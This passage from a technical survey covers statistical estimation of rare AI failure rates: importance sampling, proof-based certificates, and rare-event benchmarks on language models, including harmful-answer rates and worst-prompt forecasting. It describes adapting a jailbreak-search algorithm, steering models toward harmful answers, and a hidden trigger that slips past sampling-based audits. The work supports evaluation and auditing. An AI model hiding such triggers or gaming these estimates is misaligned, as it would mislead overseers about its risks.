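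The estimate is still unbiased, because the proposal can produce an input below −4.26. It does so about once in 10¹⁹ draws, and such an input has a weight of about 50 trillion. These rare inputs bring the average over all possible runs up to the true rate, but no real run will contain one. The usual diagnostic, the variance of a single test's score divided by the square of the true rate, doesn't help either. Its actual value is about 3 × 10¹⁹, but a tester who calculates it from the results gets about 5.

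Arief and colleagues prove that this generally happens in a two-sided example of this kind. As failures get rarer, the true relative variance grows exponentially. But unless the number of tests does too, the estimate almost certainly settles on the probability of the cause the proposal covers, and the measured variance stays small.

A high proportion of failures among the tests therefore does not show that the proposal is good. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for the estimate to converge on the true rate, even in a series of problems where μ shrinks towards zero. The number of tests, n, must be far larger than the likelihood ratio divided by μ for nearly all failing inputs as they occur naturally, that is, drawn from D restricted to F. In the example, ten out of eleven natural failures lie below −4.26,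 where the likelihood ratio divided by μ is at least 4 × 10¹⁸. With plain sampling, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the condition requires only that n be far larger than 1/μ.

Mixing ordinary tests into the proposal limits the weights but doesn't make the estimate reliable. Suppose the tester draws half the inputs from D and half from the curve centred on 4.75, so that no weight can exceed 2. Of 10,000 tests, 5,000 come from D, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.26 is about 5%. So in about 19 runs out of 20, the estimate is again close to 10⁻⁶. In the other run, a single failure with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 18 times too high.

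### What a certificate needs

Suppose someone has proved that every failing input lies in a set S, and write P(S) for the probability of S under D. The tester draws n inputs from D restricted to S and none of them fails. The failure rate inside S is μ/P(S), and by the rule of three it is at most 3/n at 95% confidence. Therefore

μ ≤ 3 · P(S)/n.

If P(S) is 10⁻⁴ and n is 30,000, the bound is 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling needs 300 million clean tests for that.

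Other proposals can also support a certificate. Let w be the largest likelihood ratio of any input in S. As with a model whose inputs in use differ from those in testing, μ is at most w times the failure rate under q, so n clean tests give

μ ≤ 3w/n.

The proposal must therefore come with an upper limit on its likelihood ratio that holds throughout a set proved to contain F. The curve centred on 4.75 has no such limit, because its ratio grows indefinitely as the input becomes more negative. The half-and-half mixture has one, since w is at most 2 everywhere, but the resulting bound on the failure rate is 6/n, twice the bound from plain sampling.

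D restricted to S is the best proposal for this purpose because it has the smallest possible w, which is P(S). For any proposal q, D(x) is at most w·q(x) for every x in S, so P(S) is at most w times the probability of S under q. That probability is at most 1, so w is at least P(S).

Better analysis of the results can't reduce the number of tests needed if the failures may lie anywhere in S. As long as no single input has much weight, S can be divided into P(S)/ε pieces that each have probability ε under D. The pieces' probabilities under q add up to at most 1, so at least one piece has probability at most ε/P(S) under q. If the model fails only on that piece, a tester needs about 3 · P(S)/ε tests to have a 95% chance of hitting it. With P(S) = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁸, there are 10,000 pieces, so the tester again needs about 30,000 tests. Scattering the failures at random inside S extends the argument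 to testers who choose each input after seeing earlier results.

Importance sampling needs fewer tests than plain sampling by a factor of 1/P(S), and this saving comes entirely from the proof about S. For a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁸, about 3 million tests are needed if P(S) is 10⁻², and about 300 if it is 10⁻⁶. Without a proof, S must contain every input, so P(S) is 1 and the number of tests is 3/ε again.

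The tester also needs a way to draw from S. If D is a log of messages and only one in 10,000 belongs to S, the tester must search about 300 million messages to collect 30,000 from S.

When some tests do fail, the tester needs a bound for weighted counts. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) points out that standard inequalities, including Hoeffding's, hold for weighted estimates at any finite number of samples. If every weight lies between 0 and w, Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

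μ ≤ estimate + w · √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

For the half-and-half mixture with 10,000 tests, this adds about 2.4 percentage points to the estimate. The resulting upper bound is valid, and it is more than 20,000 times higher than the one the tester would have taken from the narrow interval. Inequalities that use the variance can give a tighter bound, but they also need a limit on the weights.

### Proving part of a program and sampling the rest

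*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) automates the combination of proof and sampling for ordinary software. Its tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs into regions according to the branches the program takes. It then uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to try to prove that every input in a region gives an acceptable result. If the solver can't decide, DiSE runs the program on random inputs from that region alone.

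One of the paper's examples is a safety monitor that reads a whole number. Small numbers are much more common than large ones, and the monitor can fail only when the number is at least 50 and a complicated condition holds. One call to the solver proves that all inputs below 50 are safe. The remaining inputs have a total probability of 0.0057, so one test drawn from them is worth about 176 drawn from the whole distribution. By the containing-set formula, about 17,000 of these tests without a failure would certify a failure rate of one in a million, compared with 3 million from the whole distribution.

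The error in DiSE's estimate has up to three parts. Regions that DiSE has sampled contribute their statistical error, multiplied by their probability. Regions it has neither proved nor sampled contribute their entire probability, because any input there might fail. The third part is any error in the regions' probabilities. Ray and Thakkar prove that, with the stated confidence, the true rate differs from the estimate by at most the sum of these parts, no matter when the tool stops. A tester can use importance sampling to estimate a region's probability, but only with an error bound that also holds no matter when the sampling stops. With such a bound, a poor proposal widens the interval instead of making it wrong, as the proposal in the two-cause example did.

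One experiment compared DiSE with plain sampling for determining whether an event's rate was above or below a given threshold. The event's true probability was about 0.67%. DiSE needed about 520 runs however close the threshold was to the true rate. Plain sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000 runs when the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

On 126 programs from a software-verification competition, with 2,000 runs allowed for each, the results were more even. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 programs and plain sampling found it for none, but plain sampling gave the narrower interval on 62. Its median error was also smaller, at 0.05 percentage points compared with 0.3 for DiSE. DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs and simple arithmetic, and it needs a D in which each input varies independently of the others.

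### A proposal from the developer

It is natural to ask the developer for a proposal, because a developer usually knows more than an outside tester about where a model is likely to fail. But a developer who knew of both causes in the earlier example could supply the curve centred on 4.75, and the 5,000 failures it produces might even make the developer look candid. The tester could check the formula for q, recalculate every weight and rerun every test, and would still get 10⁻⁶. A succinct proof that the developer had sampled correctly would also be valid.

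The tester can often work out the largest likelihood ratio from the formulas for D and q without trusting anyone. But the developer has to prove that S contains every failing input. Black-box tests can't establish this without many queries, but an analysis of committed weights could.

Even when the proposal comes with no proof, the estimate of 10⁻⁶ is good evidence that the model fails at least that often, because any failures the proposal misses can only make the true rate higher.

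### Dominating points

Limiting the likelihood ratios is a problem in geometry when the inputs follow a normal distribution. Suppose D is the standard normal distribution in several dimensions, and let a be the failing input closest to the centre, which is also the most likely one. Draw a flat boundary through a, at right angles to the line from the centre. If the tester uses a bell curve centred on a as the proposal, the likelihood ratio of an input x is

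e^(−|a|²/2) · e^(−a·(x − a)),

where |a| is the distance of a from the centre. On the far side of the boundary, a·(x − a) is positive, so the second factor is below 1 and the likelihood ratio is at most e^(−|a|²/2). On the near side it can be enormous.

If there are failing inputs on the near side, the tester finds the most likely of them and adds a second bell curve centred there. The tester repeats this until every failing input is on the far side of some boundary. The centres of these bell curves are called dominating points. If there are r of them and the proposal draws from each bell curve equally often, no failing input has a likelihood ratio above r · e^(−|a|²/2), where a is still the dominating point closest to the centre of the original distribution.

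The two-cause example has dominating points at 4.75 and −4.26. With both in the proposal, 10,000 tests give an estimated failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, with a typical error of about 3%. The difficulty is knowing when all the dominating points have been found.

### Known networks and forests

A tester with white-box access can answer that question by solving an optimisation problem. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) does this for neural networks whose units replace negative totals with zero, and for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It defines the rare event as an output above some threshold.

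Their method writes the model as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit of the network gets a variable that is 1 if the unit passes its total on and 0 if it outputs zero, and the rest of the network becomes linear constraints. A solver finds the failing input closest to the centre, which is the first dominating point. The method then adds a constraint that rules out everything on the far side of that point's boundary, runs the solver again, and repeats. When no failing input satisfies all the constraints, the list of dominating points is complete.

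That final report is a proof of coverage because it shows that F lies inside the union of the far sides, which can serve as S. The list also gives a bound on μ before any testing. Suppose there are 217 dominating points, all at least six standard deviations from the centre. Each far side has a probability below 10⁻⁹, so μ is below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The likelihood ratio on F is at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, so by Hoeffding's inequality 50,000 tests bring the upper limit down to the estimate plus 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. This assumes that the solver makes no rounding errors.

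Bai and colleagues prove that as the threshold rises and the event becomes rarer, the method's relative variance grows no faster than a power of the threshold, while that of plain sampling grows exponentially. Their proof covers inputs that follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

The first tests of the method used models with two inputs and 50,000 samples for each estimate. They compared it with a proposal that spread its samples evenly over a square known to contain the failures. As the event became rarer, the relative error for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units rose from 2.5 to 10 with dominating points and from 5 to 55 with the even spread. For a forest of three trees with about 600 nodes each, the error rose from 2.5 to 5 with dominating points and from 5 to 40 with the even spread.

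Bai and colleagues ran a more realistic test on data from a gamma-ray telescope, where a model reads ten measurements of an image and decides whether a gamma ray caused it. They took an image that both of their models classified correctly, added random noise to the measurements, and estimated how often the noise changed the answer. The ten-tree forest had 53 dominating points. The network had 217 dominating points, even though it had only two hidden layers of 20 units.

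The resulting intervals were narrow. That alone is little evidence that they are correct, as the two-cause example shows, but here the search for dominating points ends only when the solver finds no failures left to cover.

The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of units in the network or nodes in the forest, but the time to solve the program can grow much faster. A network with 40 units has up to 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, patterns of units switched on and off. A good solver rules out most of them without checking each one, but in the worst case its time grows exponentially, because the final step must solve the same kind of logic problem that makes exact analysis of the weights hard. The telescope network needed 217 successful searches and a last one to show that nothing remained. A large language model has far more units, its inputs are words rather than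 draws from a normal distribution, and its attention layers don't reduce to linear pieces.

### Learning a containing set from tests

Testers often can't read the system's code. For this case, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents Deep-PrAE, a method that replaces the missing proof with an assumption about the shape of F.

The assumption, called orthogonal monotonicity, is that if the system fails on some input, it also fails on every input at least as extreme in each coordinate. Suppose a car must stop behind another, and the two coordinates are how hard the front car brakes and how wet the road is. If the car behind stops safely at one level of braking and wetness, the assumption implies that it also stops safely whenever the braking is no harder and the road no wetter. One safe test therefore shows that a rectangle of inputs is safe. The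 region outside all the rectangles found this way contains every failure and can serve as S. This extends the earlier example in which one test at 1 − ε certified a model known to fail only above a threshold.

The region's jagged edge has too many corners, and each corner can add a dominating point. In a two-dimensional example, using the region directly gave 64 dominating points, while the true failing set had two. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a small neural network to separate safe tests from failures, then adjusts it to label fewer inputs safe until all the inputs it labels safe lie inside a cleared rectangle. If monotonicity holds, the network never labels a failing input safe, though it may label safe inputs failing.

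In its second stage, which doesn't run the system under test, Deep-PrAE uses the same kind of mixed-integer program as Bai and colleagues to find the dominating points of the region that its own network classifies as failing. It then estimates the probability of that region by importance sampling.

Because the region may be larger than F, Deep-PrAE is designed to give an upper bound on μ. Arief and colleagues define a method as having an efficiency certificate if it estimates μ to within a chosen percentage, with a chosen confidence, using a number of samples that grows only as a power of ln(1/μ). Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles ln(1/μ), so if the power is 2, the method needs four times as many samples, while plain sampling needs a million times as many. The relaxed certificate requires only that the estimate is unlikely to be much too low, and allows it to be too high by any amount. Deep-PrAE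 has the relaxed certificate if F is monotone and the region meets some technical conditions.

These certificates are weaker than one with a stated ε, α and n, because they describe how the number of samples grows but don't guarantee that a particular number is enough.

Arief and colleagues tested the method on four problems in their longer paper. They compared it mainly with the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events.

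| Problem | True failure rate | Samples | Deep-PrAE's upper bound | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, two causes of failure | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ at one setting | 30,000 | Above the truth | Cross-entropy with one bell curve about 50% too low; splitting 30–40% too low |
| Five inputs, failure outside a ball | 1.18 × 10⁻⁸ at one setting | Several sizes, beyond 20,000 | Above the truth | Cross-entropy with 25, 50 or 75 bell curves too low |
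| Ten-step random walk | Not stated | 30,000 | Up to 2.5 times the truth | Plain sampling still had a 15% relative error after 1 million samples |
| Car following another car | Unknown | 10,000 | Consistent with the other estimates | Plain sampling found no crashes |

In the first problem, the cross-entropy method with one bell curve found only one of the two dominating points. It missed half of the failure probability, yet its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. It did well with two bell curves, but a tester would have to know in advance that two were needed. The ball is harder because every point on its surface is a dominating point. Adding bell curves reduced the method's error but did not eliminate it, and the reported errors were again small.

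The driving problem simulates a car following a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The front car changes its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 inputs. At one setting, working directly with the cleared rectangles gave 5,644 dominating points, and Deep-PrAE's network reduced this to 42. Splitting and the cross-entropy method with one bell curve both gave stable estimates. Two other methods gave higher estimates even though they could also miss failures, so the stable estimates were probably too low.

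The driving result relies on crashes being monotone in those 15 inputs. Arief and colleagues plotted slices through five of them, two at a time, and the crashes looked monotone in every plot. They describe the problem as close to monotone, but the plots don't prove monotonicity. If the car had a fault that appeared only under gentle braking, the fault could lie inside a rectangle treated as safe because of a single safe test, and the upper bound would leave it out.

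The number of input variables also limits how tight the bound can be. One term in the theorem on how much Deep-PrAE overestimates the failure rate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the d-th root of the number of first-stage tests, where d is the number of input variables. With 15 variables, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many tests.

Arief and colleagues calculate that Deep-PrAE could assess whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ with 1,000 simulation runs in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. Without further assumptions, 1,000 random tests without a failure bound the failure rate at only 0.3%. The 300,000-fold tighter bound comes from assuming monotonicity. For systems whose failures aren't monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping to new coordinates in which they are, but a certificate would then need a proof that the mapping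 works for failures nobody has seen.

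## Experiments on language models: how well rare failures can be estimated

To test an estimation method's accuracy, researchers need rare failures whose true rates they know. Small models make this possible because researchers can run them billions of times and count the failures.

### A benchmark with known answers

Wu and Hilton built such a benchmark from three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and Python code. Each model receives a random input of 21 to 34 tokens and, at temperature zero, outputs the next token to which it assigns the highest probability. The model "fails" if this is a particular target token, though the output is harmless.

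The inputs come from eight distributions, including hexadecimal digits, Spanish words, Python code that ends in a colon, and capital letters after the words "He screamed". Each token is independent of the others, so most inputs look like shuffled text.

For each of the 24 pairings of a model with a distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often it ranked each token first. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Two pairings had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so there were 5,926 targets in total. Each estimation method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. Plain sampling with that many runs would usually produce no failures.

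Even 4.3 billion runs give only a rough estimate of how often the rarest tokens occur. A token with a true rate of 10⁻⁹ comes up about 4.3 times on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) calculates that the measured rate of such a token has a typical error of 48%. The error falls to 15% at a rate of 10⁻⁸ and to 5% at 10⁻⁷.

### Scoring an estimate

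Squared error is a poor way to score estimates this small. If the true rate is 10⁻⁶, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², which looks excellent. Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate μ to the estimate μ̂:

loss = μ/μ̂ − ln(μ/μ̂) − 1.

An exact estimate has a loss of zero. For a true rate of 10⁻⁶, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The gap widens as errors grow. When the estimate is off by a factor of 1,000, the loss is 992 if it is too low and 5.9 if it is too high. This asymmetry suits safety work, where false reassurance is usually worse than a false alarm.

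The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several of the methods often return zero. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on the other tokens, which required knowing those tokens' true rates. A real tester couldn't make this correction, so the scores measure how informative a method's estimates are, not how accurate they would be in practice.

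### Searching for failures

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. Both look for a proposal distribution q that makes the target token more common, and both use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the target's score. (The model gives every possible next token a score and ranks them by it.)

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) treats each position in the input separately. It calculates how much each token at that position would raise the target's score on average, and makes the helpful tokens more common in q. The averages depend on q, so the method draws 256 inputs, updates q and repeats this 256 times. It can miss combinations of tokens, such as when the model outputs the target only if the last two tokens are the same, because no single token helps by itself.

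Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) looks at the whole input x. Its proposal is

q(x) ∝ D(x) · e^(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's score and T controls how strongly q favours high scores. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so the method takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it suggests replacing one token, guided by the gradient, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the suggestions from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method in this way, as long as someone can calculate the likelihood ratios.

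### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

The other two methods do not require any observed failures. They run the model on random inputs from D, record its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) or its scores, and extrapolate to the rare cases.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) measures how far the target's score falls below the highest score on each input. It fits a normal distribution to these gaps and uses it to estimate how often the gap would fall to zero, much as RoMA does for image classifiers.

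Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the 512 activations from which the model calculates its final scores. It splits each input's activations into two parts, one along a chosen direction that leads towards the target token and the other containing the remainder. It then pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to find this share without checking every pair.

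QLD can need far fewer samples than plain sampling when both parts contribute equally to the target, but it saves no samples when only one part matters. In Wu and Hilton's example, the two parts are independent and normally distributed, and the target appears when their sum is very large. Estimating a rate μ then takes about 1/√μ samples, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ takes about 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

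### What the 2024 benchmark found

The table gives each method's average loss over the eight distributions. The constant, a proxy for plain sampling, is the best single guess for all tokens in a pairing.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

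The importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, gave the best estimates, while GLD hardly improved on the constant estimate. ITGIS did best on the smallest model, but MHIS did better than ITGIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

These errors are still large. A method whose estimates were always 3.8 times too low, or always 11 times too high, would score about the same as MHIS on the four-layer model. The results also varied a lot between distributions. On the same model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for one kind of prompt and 2.30 for another, for which the constant scored 2.49.

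Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce a rare output can fail even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. But treating the hash as random immediately gives a good estimate of the chosen hash's probability.

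For now, QLD's assumptions limit its accuracy. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its performance improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Suppose 40% of inputs score above a first level, 40% of those score above a second level, and so on. After 15 stages, the remaining share is 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million. A couple of thousand samples are enough to estimate the share at each stage, as long as the tester can draw samples from above each level. To get them, the method copies the inputs that passed, changes each copy slightly at random, and rejects any change that drops the score back below the level.

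Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019). Small random moves are easy with images, because a pixel can get slightly brighter or darker, but in text the smallest possible move replaces a whole token.

Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by moving the model's final activations instead of its input. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), tracks 2,000 activation vectors. Each vector's score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it is negative until the target ranks first. At each stage, the method sets the level so that 40% of the vectors pass, copies those vectors, and then moves every vector up to 900 times.

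The moves have to keep the activations realistic, or the method would measure the probability of something that never happens. Parulekar and Liu rescale the activations to be uncorrelated and assume that each independently follows a Student t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. The estimates can depend strongly on how heavy the tails are. In one check, they estimated the probabilities of 12 target tokens for the two-layer model on hexadecimal inputs. With a normal curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. With the t-distribution they had chosen, only one was, and with still heavier tails, none were. For two other input distributions, the choice of tails made little difference.

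A tester who didn't know the true rates would have trouble noticing the problem, because repeating the method gives similar wrong answers, as it does when a proposal misses a cause of failure. Parulekar and Liu repeated 264 of their estimates five times each. The median spread between runs was no more than about 25%, while the errors across different tokens commonly ranged from a factor of five to a factor of more than 1,000.

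GA-AMLS can also move to activations that no text would produce, and it does not detect when this happens.

### How the loss changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates, including zeros, without first correcting them using the true rates. Their Shifted-Power Bregman loss is

loss = μ^(κ−2) · ∫ (t − μ)/(t + s)^κ dt, from t = μ to t = μ̂.

The exponent κ sets how much more the formula penalizes a low estimate than a high one. At κ = 1.5 the penalties are about equal, with a loss of about 3 for an estimate ten times too low or ten times too high. At κ = 2 the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, apart from the tiny constant s, which keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu can also give extra weight to the rarest tokens.

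They ran the new method and the three stronger 2024 methods on the same benchmark, after fixing a bug in QLD's published code. The table shows the average losses.

| Method | κ = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | κ = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
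| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

Importance sampling ranked first in 2024 but now ranks last. It often found no failures for the rarest tokens, and the 2024 correction had replaced those zeros with a sensible small number. The penalty for a zero depends on s. With κ = 1.5 and the value of s used here, the penalty is about 30 for a true rate of 10⁻⁹ and about 1,065 for a true rate of 10⁻⁶. The exact averages for MHIS and ITGIS are therefore not very informative, although a tester also learns little from an estimate of zero.

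Whether QLD or GA-AMLS scores better depends on κ because their errors differ. QLD usually overestimates, and at κ = 2 the penalty for an estimate 1,000 times too high is only about 6. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its estimates are sometimes far too low. Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD might therefore be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks.

I would not rely on QLD's bias as a safety margin, because its estimates must include some severe underestimates. At κ = 2, the worst possible overestimate, an estimate of 1 for a rate of 10⁻⁹, gives a loss of about 20, but QLD's average losses are 2,017 and 857.

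GA-AMLS's lead at κ = 1.5 is also less secure than it looks. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens whose true rates were measured least reliably, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. It kept its advantage on tokens that are rare but fairly well measured, those that appeared between 50 and 200 times in the 4.3 billion runs.

QLD overestimates because it treats its two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. Suppose each part is +10 on one input in 2,000, −10 on another one in 2,000, and zero on the rest, and the two parts are never nonzero on the same input. They are then uncorrelated. If the target appears only when both parts are +10, its true rate is zero, but QLD would combine parts from different inputs and estimate a rate of one in four million. Other kinds of dependence would make the estimate too low. According to Parulekar and Liu, language models' activations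 contain extreme outliers, and in the experiments these mostly led to overestimates.

GA-AMLS takes a lot of computation on models this small. One estimate for the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 for QLD, and used about as much arithmetic as running the model on 7.6 million random inputs. That many runs would produce a one-in-a-million token about eight times, and the same runs could be reused for every other target. GA-AMLS should compare better with random sampling on larger models, because it repeats only the last step of the model's calculation, but nobody has yet shown that it remains accurate on them.

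### Harmful answers to a single prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studies complete answers to realistic prompts. This is much closer to the case of a chatbot giving harmful advice than testing which token a model ranks first after shuffled text. The paper fixes one prompt x at a time and estimates its failure probability p(x).

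One experiment drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, from five openly published models. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows how many requests produced a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token, and how many produced at least one among the 10,000 sampled answers.

| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 |
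|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

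Angell and colleagues estimate p(x) with fewer samples by using importance sampling, with a modified copy of the model as the proposal. They compare the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to the copy's activations as it generates text. This makes the copy much more likely to give harmful answers. Building the copy requires access to the model's weights.

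A long answer can have an enormous likelihood ratio because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. The proposal therefore samples only the first few tokens from the modified copy and the rest from the original model. It can also blend the two models' probabilities at each of those early tokens. Angell and colleagues choose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests, then use those settings for every request.

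With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The paper reports that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. The evidence is weakest for probabilities this low, because 10,000 ordinary samples for a request with p(x) = 10⁻⁴ contain one harmful answer on average, and none 37% of the time.

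Blending the original model with the modified copy limits the likelihood ratios. For example, if the original model has half the weight at each of the first ten tokens, no answer has a ratio above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But without a proof of where the failures lie, a bound based on that limit would be 1,024 times looser than the one from plain sampling. The estimate's accuracy depends on the modified copy giving the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

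Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change its p(x) by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore little help in predicting p(x) for another, and a developer who wants to know μ still has to account for the range of prompts in D.

*Rare event analysis of large language models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also uses complete answers, which it samples with random walks. According to Parulekar and Liu, this avoids their own method's problem of impossible activations but requires generating full texts repeatedly.

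### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues use the highest values of p(x) in a small set of prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a larger set will be.

Suppose the most dangerous 1% of test prompts have p(x) above 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous 0.1% have p(x) above 10⁻⁶. Making the group ten times smaller cuts the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6 (ignoring the minus sign). The forecast is based on the assumption that each further tenfold reduction does the same, so the exponent falls to 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and to about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. The worst of 100,000 would therefore fail about four times in 10,000 tries.

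Formally, Jones and colleagues give each prompt the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

For each of the ten highest scores, Jones and colleagues take the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They fit a straight line to these values and extend it to make the forecast. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three curves that the largest values of many random quantities tend to follow. The theory behind these curves doesn't determine which one applies to language models, or how many prompts are needed before the pattern appears. They chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training.

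In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, "failure" meant producing one specified sentence. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of a specified sentence, so the researchers could measure p(x) without sampling, even when it was tiny. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four versions of Anthropic's Claude models.

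The Gumbel-tail forecasts had a mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, had a mean error of 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. For forecasts about 10,000 prompts, increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 cut the mean error from 2.2 orders to 1.3.

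Overall, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2,500. The developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

In the best-known result, 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude. Each topic had 100,000 prompts, enough for only one such test per model, so this figure is probably based on at most 76 forecasts.

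Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts would have a p(x) above some threshold when very few or none of the test prompts did. The mean error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled many answers to each prompt and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time they were right about whether it would exceed one half.

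Even rough forecasts can help a red-teamer with a fixed budget choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer prompts from a better one. Choosing by forecast identified the option that found the more dangerous prompt 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

The forecasts of the worst prompt covered at most 900 times as many prompts as the test set. Real services would need much larger extrapolations, such as a factor of a million to go from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but they couldn't check this because measuring the true answer would have cost too much.

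### The same sample with a different tail

All these experiments compare estimates with a known answer, so they are good evidence of the methods' accuracy on the models and behaviours tested. They can't show that a method will work on a model whose rare failures have a different cause from those tested.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and forecasts that the worst of 90,000 will have a p(x) of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose also that one prompt in 20,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model fail. There is a 95% chance that none of the 1,000 test prompts contains the trigger, in which case it has no effect on the measured p(x) values, the fitted line or the forecast. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 90,000 prompts contains it, in which case the true worst p(x) is 1.

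Access to activations doesn't remove the problem. QLD and GA-AMLS use only the activations from a sample of inputs and the last step of the model's calculation. If a trigger appears in one input in ten million, a sample of 65,536 misses it 99.3% of the time. Both methods then give the same estimate as for an otherwise identical model without the trigger. Importance sampling might find the trigger if the gradients led towards it, but a hidden trigger needn't produce such gradients.

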